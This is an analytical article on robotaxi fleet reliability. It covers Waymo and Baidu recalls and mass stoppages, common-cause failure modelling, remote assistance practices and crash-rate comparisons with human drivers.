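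In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls not knowing what a traffic break was when first encountering one after moving to California. Hogan slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway, because a patrol car swerving with its lights on is a good reason to be careful.

The June software included a better response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo said this improvement applied when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can take place without cones or construction signs, so the software might well have recognised the patrol cars as emergency vehicles and still not used the more cautious behaviour.

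### Police directing traffic by hand

Waymo filed another recall, 26E087, on the same day as the closed-lane recall, and this one did follow a collision. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

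A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and that the order to stop still applied. The car had followed the signal correctly while it could see the officer, but it needed to keep following the instruction after the officer was out of view. Teaching it to recognise more hand signals would not have solved this problem.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash. At its recent pace, the fleet drives nearly 100 million miles in 26 weeks. Only one crash of this kind is known, so the flaw may cause crashes so rarely that the delay did little harm. But if they are that rare, it is also hard to check whether the update worked. If such a crash happens about once every six months, Waymo would need some 18 months without one to be 95% confident that the new software had reduced the rate at all.

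### A repair that seems to have held

Waymo's work on gates and chains is the best candidate for a lasting repair. Its cars had been hitting gates as they closed, chains strung across driveways, and similar barriers, because the software sometimes detected them poorly and sometimes responded poorly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) counts 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone.

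Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA began investigating in May 2024. It released several improvements, the last of which reached every car by 26 December 2024. The latest collision listed in its recall filing of 12 May 2025 happened on 11 December 2024, while that update was still going out. Waymo claimed only to have made such collisions much less likely.

Nine of the collisions happened between late February and mid-December 2024, about one a month. If there really were none in the four and a half months after the update, the chance of that happening without any improvement would be less than 2%. The fleet was also growing, which makes luck an even less likely explanation.

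The table compares this repair with the others.

| Failure | First event in the filing | New software in every car | Time taken | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 2 years | No further collisions listed by May 2025 |
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 8 weeks | More violations that winter, but no citations since March 2026 |
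| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 11 weeks | At least 11 more closed-lane entries |
| Losing sight of a police officer | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 26 weeks | Too early to tell |

Waymo's fix for gates and chains took the longest and has the best record so far. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but there are plausible reasons why this problem was easier. Hitting a gate or chain leaves evidence, so the company is likely to find out. A gate means the same thing whoever put it there, whereas a car near a school bus or a police officer has to infer what people want it to do. Waymo also kept improving the software for many months before it called the problem fixed.

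NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing the gates-and-chains recall and an earlier recall that followed a collision with a utility pole, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The investigation had also found that Waymo's cars seemed to have trouble entering construction zones, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. NHTSA closed it nine months before the first car drove past a closed ramp in Phoenix.

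## One software, many cars: failures that strike together

Cars that run the same software share all its flaws, so two robotaxis that meet the same confusing obstacle will probably make the same mistake. With two human drivers, one may brake while the other swerves.

A common-cause failure is the failure of many units at once because they share a flaw or meet the same condition. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) argues against treating failures of identical software as independent. Its examples of triggers that can reach many cars on the same day include clock changes, wildfires, Halloween costumes and coordinated attacks on a security flaw. The fleet may then suffer many failures before engineers can produce a fix.

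### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers developed a simple way to calculate this risk in the 1970s, when they were studying backup equipment. The beta-factor model divides the failure rate of each unit, λ, into two parts:

rate of failures that hit one unit alone = (1 − β) × λ

rate of failures that hit all units together = β × λ

Suppose a reactor has two pumps, and each fails to start one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in a million. If β, the share of a pump's failures that come from a cause that disables both, is 10%, they fail together about one time in 10,000, or a hundred times as often.

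The same model works for a fleet, such as a hypothetical 1,000 robotaxis in one city, each driving 130 miles a day and getting stuck in the road once every 100 days on average. The table compares a fleet whose stoppages are all independent with one where β is 10%, so all 1,000 cars stop together about once every 1,000 days.

| | β = 0 | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average stoppages per year | 3,650 | 3,650 |
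| Average distance between stoppages | 13,000 miles | 13,000 miles |
| Stoppages on an ordinary day | 10 | 9 |
| Typical worst day in ten years | about 23 | 1,000 |

Even if the average number of stoppages per mile stays the same, they cause more disruption when they happen together. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, says each robotaxi blockage takes about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo. At that rate, ten recovery crews could easily handle ten stoppages a day, but would need about 33 hours to clear 1,000 simultaneous ones. Ambulances would also have fewer clear streets for detours.

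In about seven years out of ten, the second fleet would have no citywide stoppage. In those years it would have 10% fewer stoppages than the first fleet and look more reliable.

More driving in the same city does little to correct this impression. By the same reasoning as in the RAND calculation, a company would need about 30 years without a citywide stoppage to be 95% confident that such stoppages happen less than once a decade. Doubling the fleet wouldn't shorten the wait, because a power cut that affects 2,000 cars is still one event. Operating in ten similar cities would shorten it to three years for local causes such as power cuts, but not for a faulty software release that reaches every city.

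Real events rarely stop every car, so the model overstates how many cars each event stops. More elaborate versions let a shared cause affect only some of the cars.

### Two collisions with the same truck

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither car had a passenger and the damage was minor, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). The software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck faced different ways.

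Waymo began sending out a correction on 20 December and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January, 32 days after the crashes. In February it filed a recall covering 444 vehicles (Shepardson, 2024, *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error*). The update was quick compared with Waymo's later repairs, but no update could have come soon enough to prevent the second crash.

The earlier formula for expected repeats would have underestimated this risk. If this failure normally occurs once in 10 million miles, the formula gives a chance of about one in 4,500 that it would recur within ten minutes, even with all 444 cars driving at 30 miles an hour and covering about 2,200 miles in total. The formula assumes that each car meets its own hazards, but these two met the same truck. Seven Waymos similarly drove into Bay Area freeway roadworks on a single day in May 2026.

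A company can warn its cars about a hazard much faster than it can fix the software. After the first collision, the company could in principle have instructed nearby cars to keep away from the truck before anyone knew why the software had failed.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

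Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve the car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transport authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which misreads the number of stops. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion.

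The harm was serious even with the lower number of cars. SFCTA says Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED. GSMinfo reports that six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square.

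A single car waiting at a dark signal would have been a minor nuisance, and its designers intended it to ask for confirmation. The cars failed together because they all relied on the same group of people for that confirmation. Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

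*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the cars also all depended on mobile networks, which the power cut disrupted. A car with no connection could not have received an answer from an assistant, however many were available, though Waymo blamed the delays on the backlog of requests.

Waymo can now use its shared software to mark an area as blacked out, which gives every car there more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also alerts staff. These changes are sensible, but they address only blackouts. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports that gridlock in San Francisco stranded Waymos again on 4 July 2026, this time with battery trouble.

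### The Wuhan stoppage

At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, many in the middle of the road, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the stoppage began at 8:57 p.m. and that Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city, so perhaps a tenth of them stopped. There were minor collisions but no reported injuries. The Republic calls the stoppage the first mass robotaxi shutdown reported in China.

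Baidu had still not published the cause by September. The most specific explanation comes from a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), which says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped where they were. It also says one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. According to FintecDaily (2026), customer service told another passenger there was a network fault.

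Computing and network faults may affect more machines than broken parts do. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studied 96 robots that pooled what they learned. Of 30 faults, 19 began with a computing or network problem and affected 18 robots, while nine hardware faults affected six.

Stopping is a reasonable response when one car loses its connection on a quiet street. Industry analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspect that Baidu's "safe stop" did not adequately account for many cars stopping at once. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) recommends that cars pull over where they won't block lanes or ramps. Smith argues that a system might belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, which a human driver would not do.

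The stoppage also interrupted Baidu's learning. The company suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and riders could order cars again in three districts by early August, according to ifeng (2026). FintecDaily reports that each car had averaged up to 20 rides a day at its peak. A thousand cars at that rate would have provided about 2.5 million rides in those four months.

Other companies lost time too. China suspended new robotaxi permits in April, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). It resumed issuing them after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

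### Protecting the update channel

An attacker could change thousands of cars through the same system that the company uses to correct them. The basic defence is a digital signature. The company uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each update, and every car uses a matching public key to check the signature. If anyone alters the update on its way to the car, the check fails and the car does not install it.

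A signature can't protect the fleet from an attacker who steals the secret key or slips harmful code into the software before the company signs it. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring approval from several people, each with a separate key. They can also use different keys for different vehicle models, so a stolen key works on only part of the fleet.

An attacker might also try to install an earlier version that has a valid signature and a known flaw, so cars should normally refuse to install older versions. But the company may need to restore an earlier version itself, as Tesla did in October 2021. One solution is to sign the old software again under a new version number.

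A staged release limits the damage from both attacks and mistakes, but a fault triggered by a particular date could stay hidden until every car has the update.

Two United Nations regulations address these risks, and countries began applying them to new vehicle types in the early 2020s. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and to monitor and respond to attacks throughout a vehicle's life. Regulation 156 requires them to protect updates from tampering, track software versions and check whether a change affects systems that regulators have approved. If an update fails partway through, the vehicle must be able to restore the old version or reach a safe state.

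The European Union and Japan apply both regulations. The United States does not, because its carmakers certify their own vehicles. The rules help guard against outsiders and careless procedures, but they can't establish that a car will drive well after a properly signed update. For example, Waymo itself issued the August 2025 release that made its cars pass school buses.

### What the remedies cost in learning

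Running different software on different cars can stop a flaw from affecting every car. If half the fleet uses version A and half uses version B, a flaw in A affects only half the cars. However, engineers must diagnose and repair two systems, and each system gains experience half as fast. At Waymo's pace, each version would need 33 months to drive 275 million miles, instead of less than 17.

Different versions of a program may still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 students separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) warns that AI agents can share errors through their training data. In its hypothetical example, three monitoring agents from the same model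 family all mistake a brief network delay for broken hardware.

Buying from separate suppliers, or having several robotaxi companies in a city, should provide more variety in software. But each fleet also learns from fewer failures, because competitors do not share data on their failures. Different software helps little if every car relies on the same mobile network.

With an independent safety monitor, such as a separate layer that checks every planned path, the main software can still learn from the whole fleet. But the monitor needs a better response than stopping the car in the road. Otherwise, a faulty update that triggers the monitor in every car could cause the kind of mass stoppage it should prevent.

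Cities can also limit how many robotaxis operate in an area. Fewer cars means fewer miles to learn from, but a company can avoid most of that loss by moving cars elsewhere. A fleet of 1,000 split equally between two cities drives as far as before, and a local power cut can stop only 500 of its cars, though a bad software release could still stop all 1,000. The fleet will also face about twice as many local power cuts, each affecting half as many cars.

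Limits on particular places or events reduce learning more directly. San Francisco now keeps robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo, so the cars get little practice with the crowds and closed streets they have trouble with. California's ban on driverless Waymos on freeways similarly reduces practice there. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, which preserves some of the learning but probably covers far fewer miles.

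Disaster plans could prevent some harm that software can't. Smith and the law professor Matt Wansley want plans for lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and recovery crews, blocked roads, and cities where many people depend on robotaxis. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that after cars fail in a power cut, regulators should demand proof that they could handle an earthquake.

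San Francisco's fire and emergency departments want their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software. The company would not commit to this at a hearing in March, according to KQED. The link would be useful, but the cars would then share one more input, and a false notice could send all of them away from a large part of the city.

Waymo planned ahead for the storm that flooded San Francisco streets on 18 November 2026. It reduced its Bay Area fleet before pausing service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, so fewer cars could get stuck.

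Cars that pause early miss the rare conditions their engineers most need to study. Waymo kept its San Francisco service running for almost six hours after the first traffic lights failed in December 2025. If it had stopped at noon, its cars would have blocked far fewer streets, but its engineers would have had much less footage of junctions without working lights to use before the next power cut.

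## Remote helpers and operating limits

A robotaxi company can reduce the problems caused by flaws in its driving software without changing the software. Remote helpers can assist a car that is unsure what to do, and the company can keep its cars away from roads, places and weather they handle badly. Engineers can learn from each request for help because it leaves a recording of a hard situation with a human's answer attached, but they get no recordings from roads the cars never use.

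### What happens when a car asks for help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. The senator's office published the replies in a single file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, from the driverless-truck company Aurora. Waymo's reply is the most detailed. A request goes roughly like this:

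1. The car comes to something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around, and sends a question. It may do so even if it could go on without an answer.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent who has passed a test for that kind of request.
3. The agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras and other sensors, then answers the question or suggests a path.
4. Meanwhile the car keeps control of its own steering and braking and continues to work on the problem. Most of the time it finds the answer before the agent does.
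5. If the agent's answer comes first, the car compares it with its current surroundings and can follow it, wait or refuse.
6. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, from whichever car sends it.

The exchange normally takes seconds. Agents don't watch the cars between requests, so they can't step in when a car makes a mistake and hasn't requested help.

Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean. In a harder case that Waymo has published, an agent suggested a path, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. It can also prompt a stopped car to creep from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, though by February nobody had used that tool outside training.

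Tesla gives its remote staff more control. According to Tesla's reply, they can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and another Chinese company, WeRide, also use remote driving.

Someone who steers a car remotely needs a fast connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the seven replies, gives average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles an hour, a car moves more than four feet in 300 milliseconds. The delay matters much less when an agent is advising a stopped car, because the agent needs far longer than that to look at the scene.

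### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The fleet then had 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent on duty, and drove more than 4 million miles a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles driven.

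These figures set an upper limit on how much help the agents could have given. If an average answer took 30 seconds and all 70 agents did nothing else, they could have answered one question for every 2.8 miles driven. The real rate must be lower, since some of the 70 deal with collisions and the others can't be busy every minute. But the staffing figure alone doesn't show that the cars rarely need help.

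All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request remote help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it reveals little about the system, because the cars resolve most requests on their own. Waymo also withheld the share of requests in which a human's answer changed what the car did, which Markey had asked for as well. Its objection is fair for the number of requests but doesn't apply to this share.

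An average also hides surges, such as the one during the San Francisco power cut. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its helpers are and takes robotaxis out of service if it has too few helpers to support them.

### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman describes today's robotaxi as a hybrid of computer and human driver, and doubts that it would be viable for general use without the human part. Koopman has no objection to this if companies do it safely, which depends on four conditions:

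- The car has to know when to ask. An overconfident network may not.
- The assistant has to understand the scene, and may need to look back at what happened before the request. A "road closed" sign could be a quarter of a mile behind the car.
- The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene could take tens of seconds or longer.
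- Assistants must rarely make dangerous mistakes, because the car often can't correct them.

The best-documented test of these conditions is the school bus incident of 12 January 2026 in Austin, which the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is still examining. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

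Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by in the lane next to the Waymo. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind the Waymo followed it, and nobody crashed.

The car had recognised that it needed help, which Koopman considers a huge technical challenge, and it had stopped when human drivers did not. The agent had enough time, since the stationary car could have waited until the bus folded its arms away. The agent also had enough authority, because the car acted on a one-word answer. But the agent either misunderstood the scene or made a slip in answering, and the car did not catch the error.

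The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the agency's findings. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report does not describe what the agent could see, so any explanation of the agent's answer is a guess. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so the agent might have missed them in a brief look. Four cars drove past, which might have suggested to the agent that the bus wasn't holding up traffic. Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage quick answers.

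The agent's error seems unlikely to have come from lacking a US driving licence or having a slow connection, both of which Markey's office asks about. The agents Waymo allows to work with a foreign licence are in the Philippines, not Michigan. The stop arms were still out when the car passed the bus, so even information several seconds old should have shown them extended.

### Advice the car can't check

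All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office considers the Austin case a reason to doubt them. The assurance is more believable when the car can check the advice with its own sensors. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the sensors detect the cyclist. But a car that asks whether a bus's signals are active does so because it can't tell, so it has little basis for overruling the answer. Koopman gives the similar example of a car that is unsure whether a traffic light is red. If the agent wrongly says it is green, the car can't be expected to work out the true colour before it enters the junction.

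A company could reduce this risk by programming the car to wait until two agents have separately answered "no" to the question about a school bus. A wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" only makes the passenger wait briefly. The second answer would help much less if both agents were looking at the same unclear picture, because they could then be wrong together, like the backup pumps.

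Remote agents also don't learn as a fleet. When a Waymo agent makes a mistake, the company withdraws the agent's certification until they have had more training, which corrects only that agent. May Mobility, a smaller robotaxi company, turns sessions its agents could have handled better into training simulations, so other agents can learn from them too.

Agents' answers can also be used to train the cars. Motional told Markey that path plans its staff have reviewed can become training data for the whole fleet. This is an advantage of remote assistance because the examples come from situations that were difficult for the software, but someone has to check them first. If a company trained its network on the answer from Austin, it would be teaching every car that it is safe to pass a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms.

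### How a limit prevents repeats

Engineers can prevent a failure from recurring by repairing the flaw, which takes weeks or months. A company can impose an operating limit within hours to reduce the miles driven in the dangerous condition, ideally to zero.

An operating limit also improves a fleet's safety record without improving the driving. Suppose a fleet drives 1% of its miles in heavy rain and has 30% of its failures on those miles. If it stops driving in heavy rain, its failures per mile fall by 29%, even though its cars would still fail just as often in heavy rain.

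Waymo's flooding recall, 26E026, began with an operating limit. On 20 April 2026, the day one of its cars detected floodwater on a San Antonio road and drove in anyway, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict its cars at times and in places where they were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. These restrictions were the entire interim remedy, and they did not change the software to make it stop for deep water.

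Floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in San Antonio earlier that month, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). After the second incident, Waymo suspended service in the city for weeks, its longest shutdown up to then, The Washington Times (2026) reports. By mid-May the cars were back on the road but still not carrying passengers.

The permanent repair took longer. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) listed it as "currently under development" and required Waymo to file a description later. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problems, and it opened the San Antonio service to all users of its app, according to Texas Public Radio.

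### Whether the flooding failures came back

Floods stalled several Waymos in San Francisco on 18 November; the water was up to three feet deep in places and covered two lanes of Oak Street, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

The recall was about cars that drove into water on faster roads. The stalled cars were blocking city streets, so they don't show that the repair had failed.

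There is also little evidence that the repair works. Testing it would require cars to encounter deep water on fast roads, which Waymo's limits make unlikely. Its cars do not use highways in San Antonio, and it had reduced its Bay Area fleet before the November storm. A summer and autumn without another car in a river could result from better software, better weather controls or dry weather.

Simulation and supervised driving in the rain can provide some of the missing evidence, but the clearest test comes when the company lifts the limit. Waymo lifted its freeway limits in June 2026 after a software update, and by November it had to recall its cars for entering closed lanes again (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

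Limits also work only for dangers that a company can predict, such as heavy rain, or put on a map, such as low-lying roads. They don't help when a road worker unexpectedly steps out with a stop sign.

### Whether this counts as full autonomy

Level 4 allows both operating limits and remote assistance. The NTSB, citing SAE's standard, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a car in driverless operation.

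In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman suggests a stricter reading, in which a Waymo that asks for help could be said to drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds and then return to Level 4, since the standard allows a car to change levels during a trip. Koopman also argues that a person can count as a driver by providing a single input. Changing Lanes describes the remote agents' job as closer to air traffic control, because they help with ambiguous situations but don't steer.

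Level 2 describes the agents' role poorly, because a Level 2 driver has to step in without being asked, whereas a Waymo agent sees the car only when the car sends a question. But Koopman is right that the agents' help isn't optional advice. In Austin, a single word from an agent led the car to pass the bus. The comparison with air traffic control also supports this, since planes would be less safe if controllers gave wrong answers.

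Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe when no remote helper answers, for example by pulling off the freeway, and Waymo's cars are meant to find a place to pull over. Vehicles that can always do this need remote helpers to finish some trips but not to avoid harm. Markey's office objects that a car waiting at the roadside for a connection has stopped providing a service. That is true, but it is much less serious than a crash. The bigger problem is that a car may not reach the roadside, as happened in Wuhan.

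By the definition used here, Waymo's service is fully autonomous within its operating limits. But its safety record is the result of the cars, the remote agents and the limits together, so a company that copied only the software could not expect the same results.

### Whether the dependence is shrinking

Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and that it expects the decline to continue. This is plausible, because common sources of confusion are the easiest to find and remove. But outsiders can't check the claim without the figures.

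Only Motional has published numbers that come close to showing a trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. Motional credits better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. But these are shares of all sessions, not rates per mile. Suppose the company began with 100 sessions over some distance, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed the same, the total over the same distance would have fallen to about 11. If the 90 obstacle sessions stayed the same, it would have risen to 1,500. The percentages fit both cases, though the first seems far more likely given the improvements Motional describes.

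Even a real fall in requests for remote help could mean either that the software can handle more situations or that it has become more confident without becoming more accurate. A company that wants to save on staff can reduce requests by letting the cars proceed when they are less certain. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know how often the cars made mistakes without requesting help, as well as how often they requested it.

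Senator Edward J. Markey has called for a federal investigation and is working on a bill to strictly limit the use of remote operators, according to his office. Outsiders can track operating limits more easily than requests for remote help, because passengers notice where a car won't go. In the autumn of 2026, Waymo loosened its limits in San Antonio and tightened them on freeways.

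## What crash records show about reliability over time

The strongest evidence that driverless cars are already reliable is that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo compares its fleet's crashes, whoever caused them, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026.

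| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

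Waymo estimates human crash rates from police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because people crash more often per mile in dense districts. It also adjusts the injury crash rate for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.

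The latest peer-reviewed study to use this method is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025). It covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types, and it too found the largest reduction at junctions. Kusano oversees safety data research at Waymo.

Chance can't explain a difference this large. With 183 injury crashes, the true reduction is probably between 79% and 85%, at 95% confidence. The three serious crashes are a much smaller sample, but they still imply a reduction of at least 85%. These ranges do not account for errors in the human benchmark.

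### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar result in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. They read companies' crash reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Of 736 crashes, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Across 50 million miles, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

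The choice of benchmark makes the most difference in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Some of the gap comes from adjusting for unreported crashes. Most of the rest is probably due to location, since the lower figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's gives extra weight to the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is about half of even the lower benchmark.

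### What is known about deaths

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. In January 2025, a human driver in a Tesla caused a pile-up in San Francisco in which an empty Waymo was hit and a 27-year-old was killed, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo and falling into the road. The third crash killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026.

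Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles, but the newspaper's list has two up to June 2026. If the list is complete, a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6% of the time. This is encouraging, but just short of the usual 95% standard.

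The RAND test is harder to pass because it uses the lower national death rate. After two deaths, passing it would require about 578 million miles. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these crashes began with human mistakes, so the simulation can't measure how often the software would make fatal mistakes of its own.

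### Whether crashes become rarer with experience

If fleet learning works, crash rates should fall as a fleet drives more. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

The 2023 figure of 57 crashes per million miles is a poor starting point. It seems to cover only Los Angeles County, because nationally it would mean about 520 crashes, more than twice as many as Teoh and colleagues counted for all companies that year. Waymo drove only about 140,000 driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2023, so the figure would represent just eight crashes. In 2024 Waymo had 69 crashes there over 5 million miles, or about 14 per million. The rate halved in 2025, but from June of that year companies no longer had to report many minor scrapes, so the rate would have fallen even if the cars had driven no better.

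Teoh and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the same standard to every year. They found that Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while the human rate barely changed. Waymo's rate fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, so a move to easier cities does not explain the drop. But the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, and a fall this large would happen by chance about one time in nine.

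*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also found a slight decline that could easily be chance. It compared incidents from a public database with the miles that all companies' autonomous cars drove in California from December 2020 to November 2024. Some of the incidents were near misses, and some happened in other states.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers has changed very little, although its total mileage has grown almost fortyfold. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* gives the same figure at 96 million miles. The rates on an earlier version of Waymo's page, from roughly 130 million miles, work out to 81%, and the latest figure is 82%.

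These totals are cumulative, so they could obscure a recent improvement. Subtracting the earlier totals from the latest ones gives about 0.61 injury crashes per million miles for the newest driving, 17% below the earlier rate of 0.74. But the human benchmark for those miles is also about 9% lower, apparently because the cars drove more in places where people crash less. Location therefore accounts for about half of the improvement, and Waymo's crash rate on its newest miles is about 83% below the human benchmark.

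This is weak evidence for fleet learning, but it does not refute the idea. Waymo expanded into new cities during this period, so engineers may have needed many repairs just to keep the crash rate steady.

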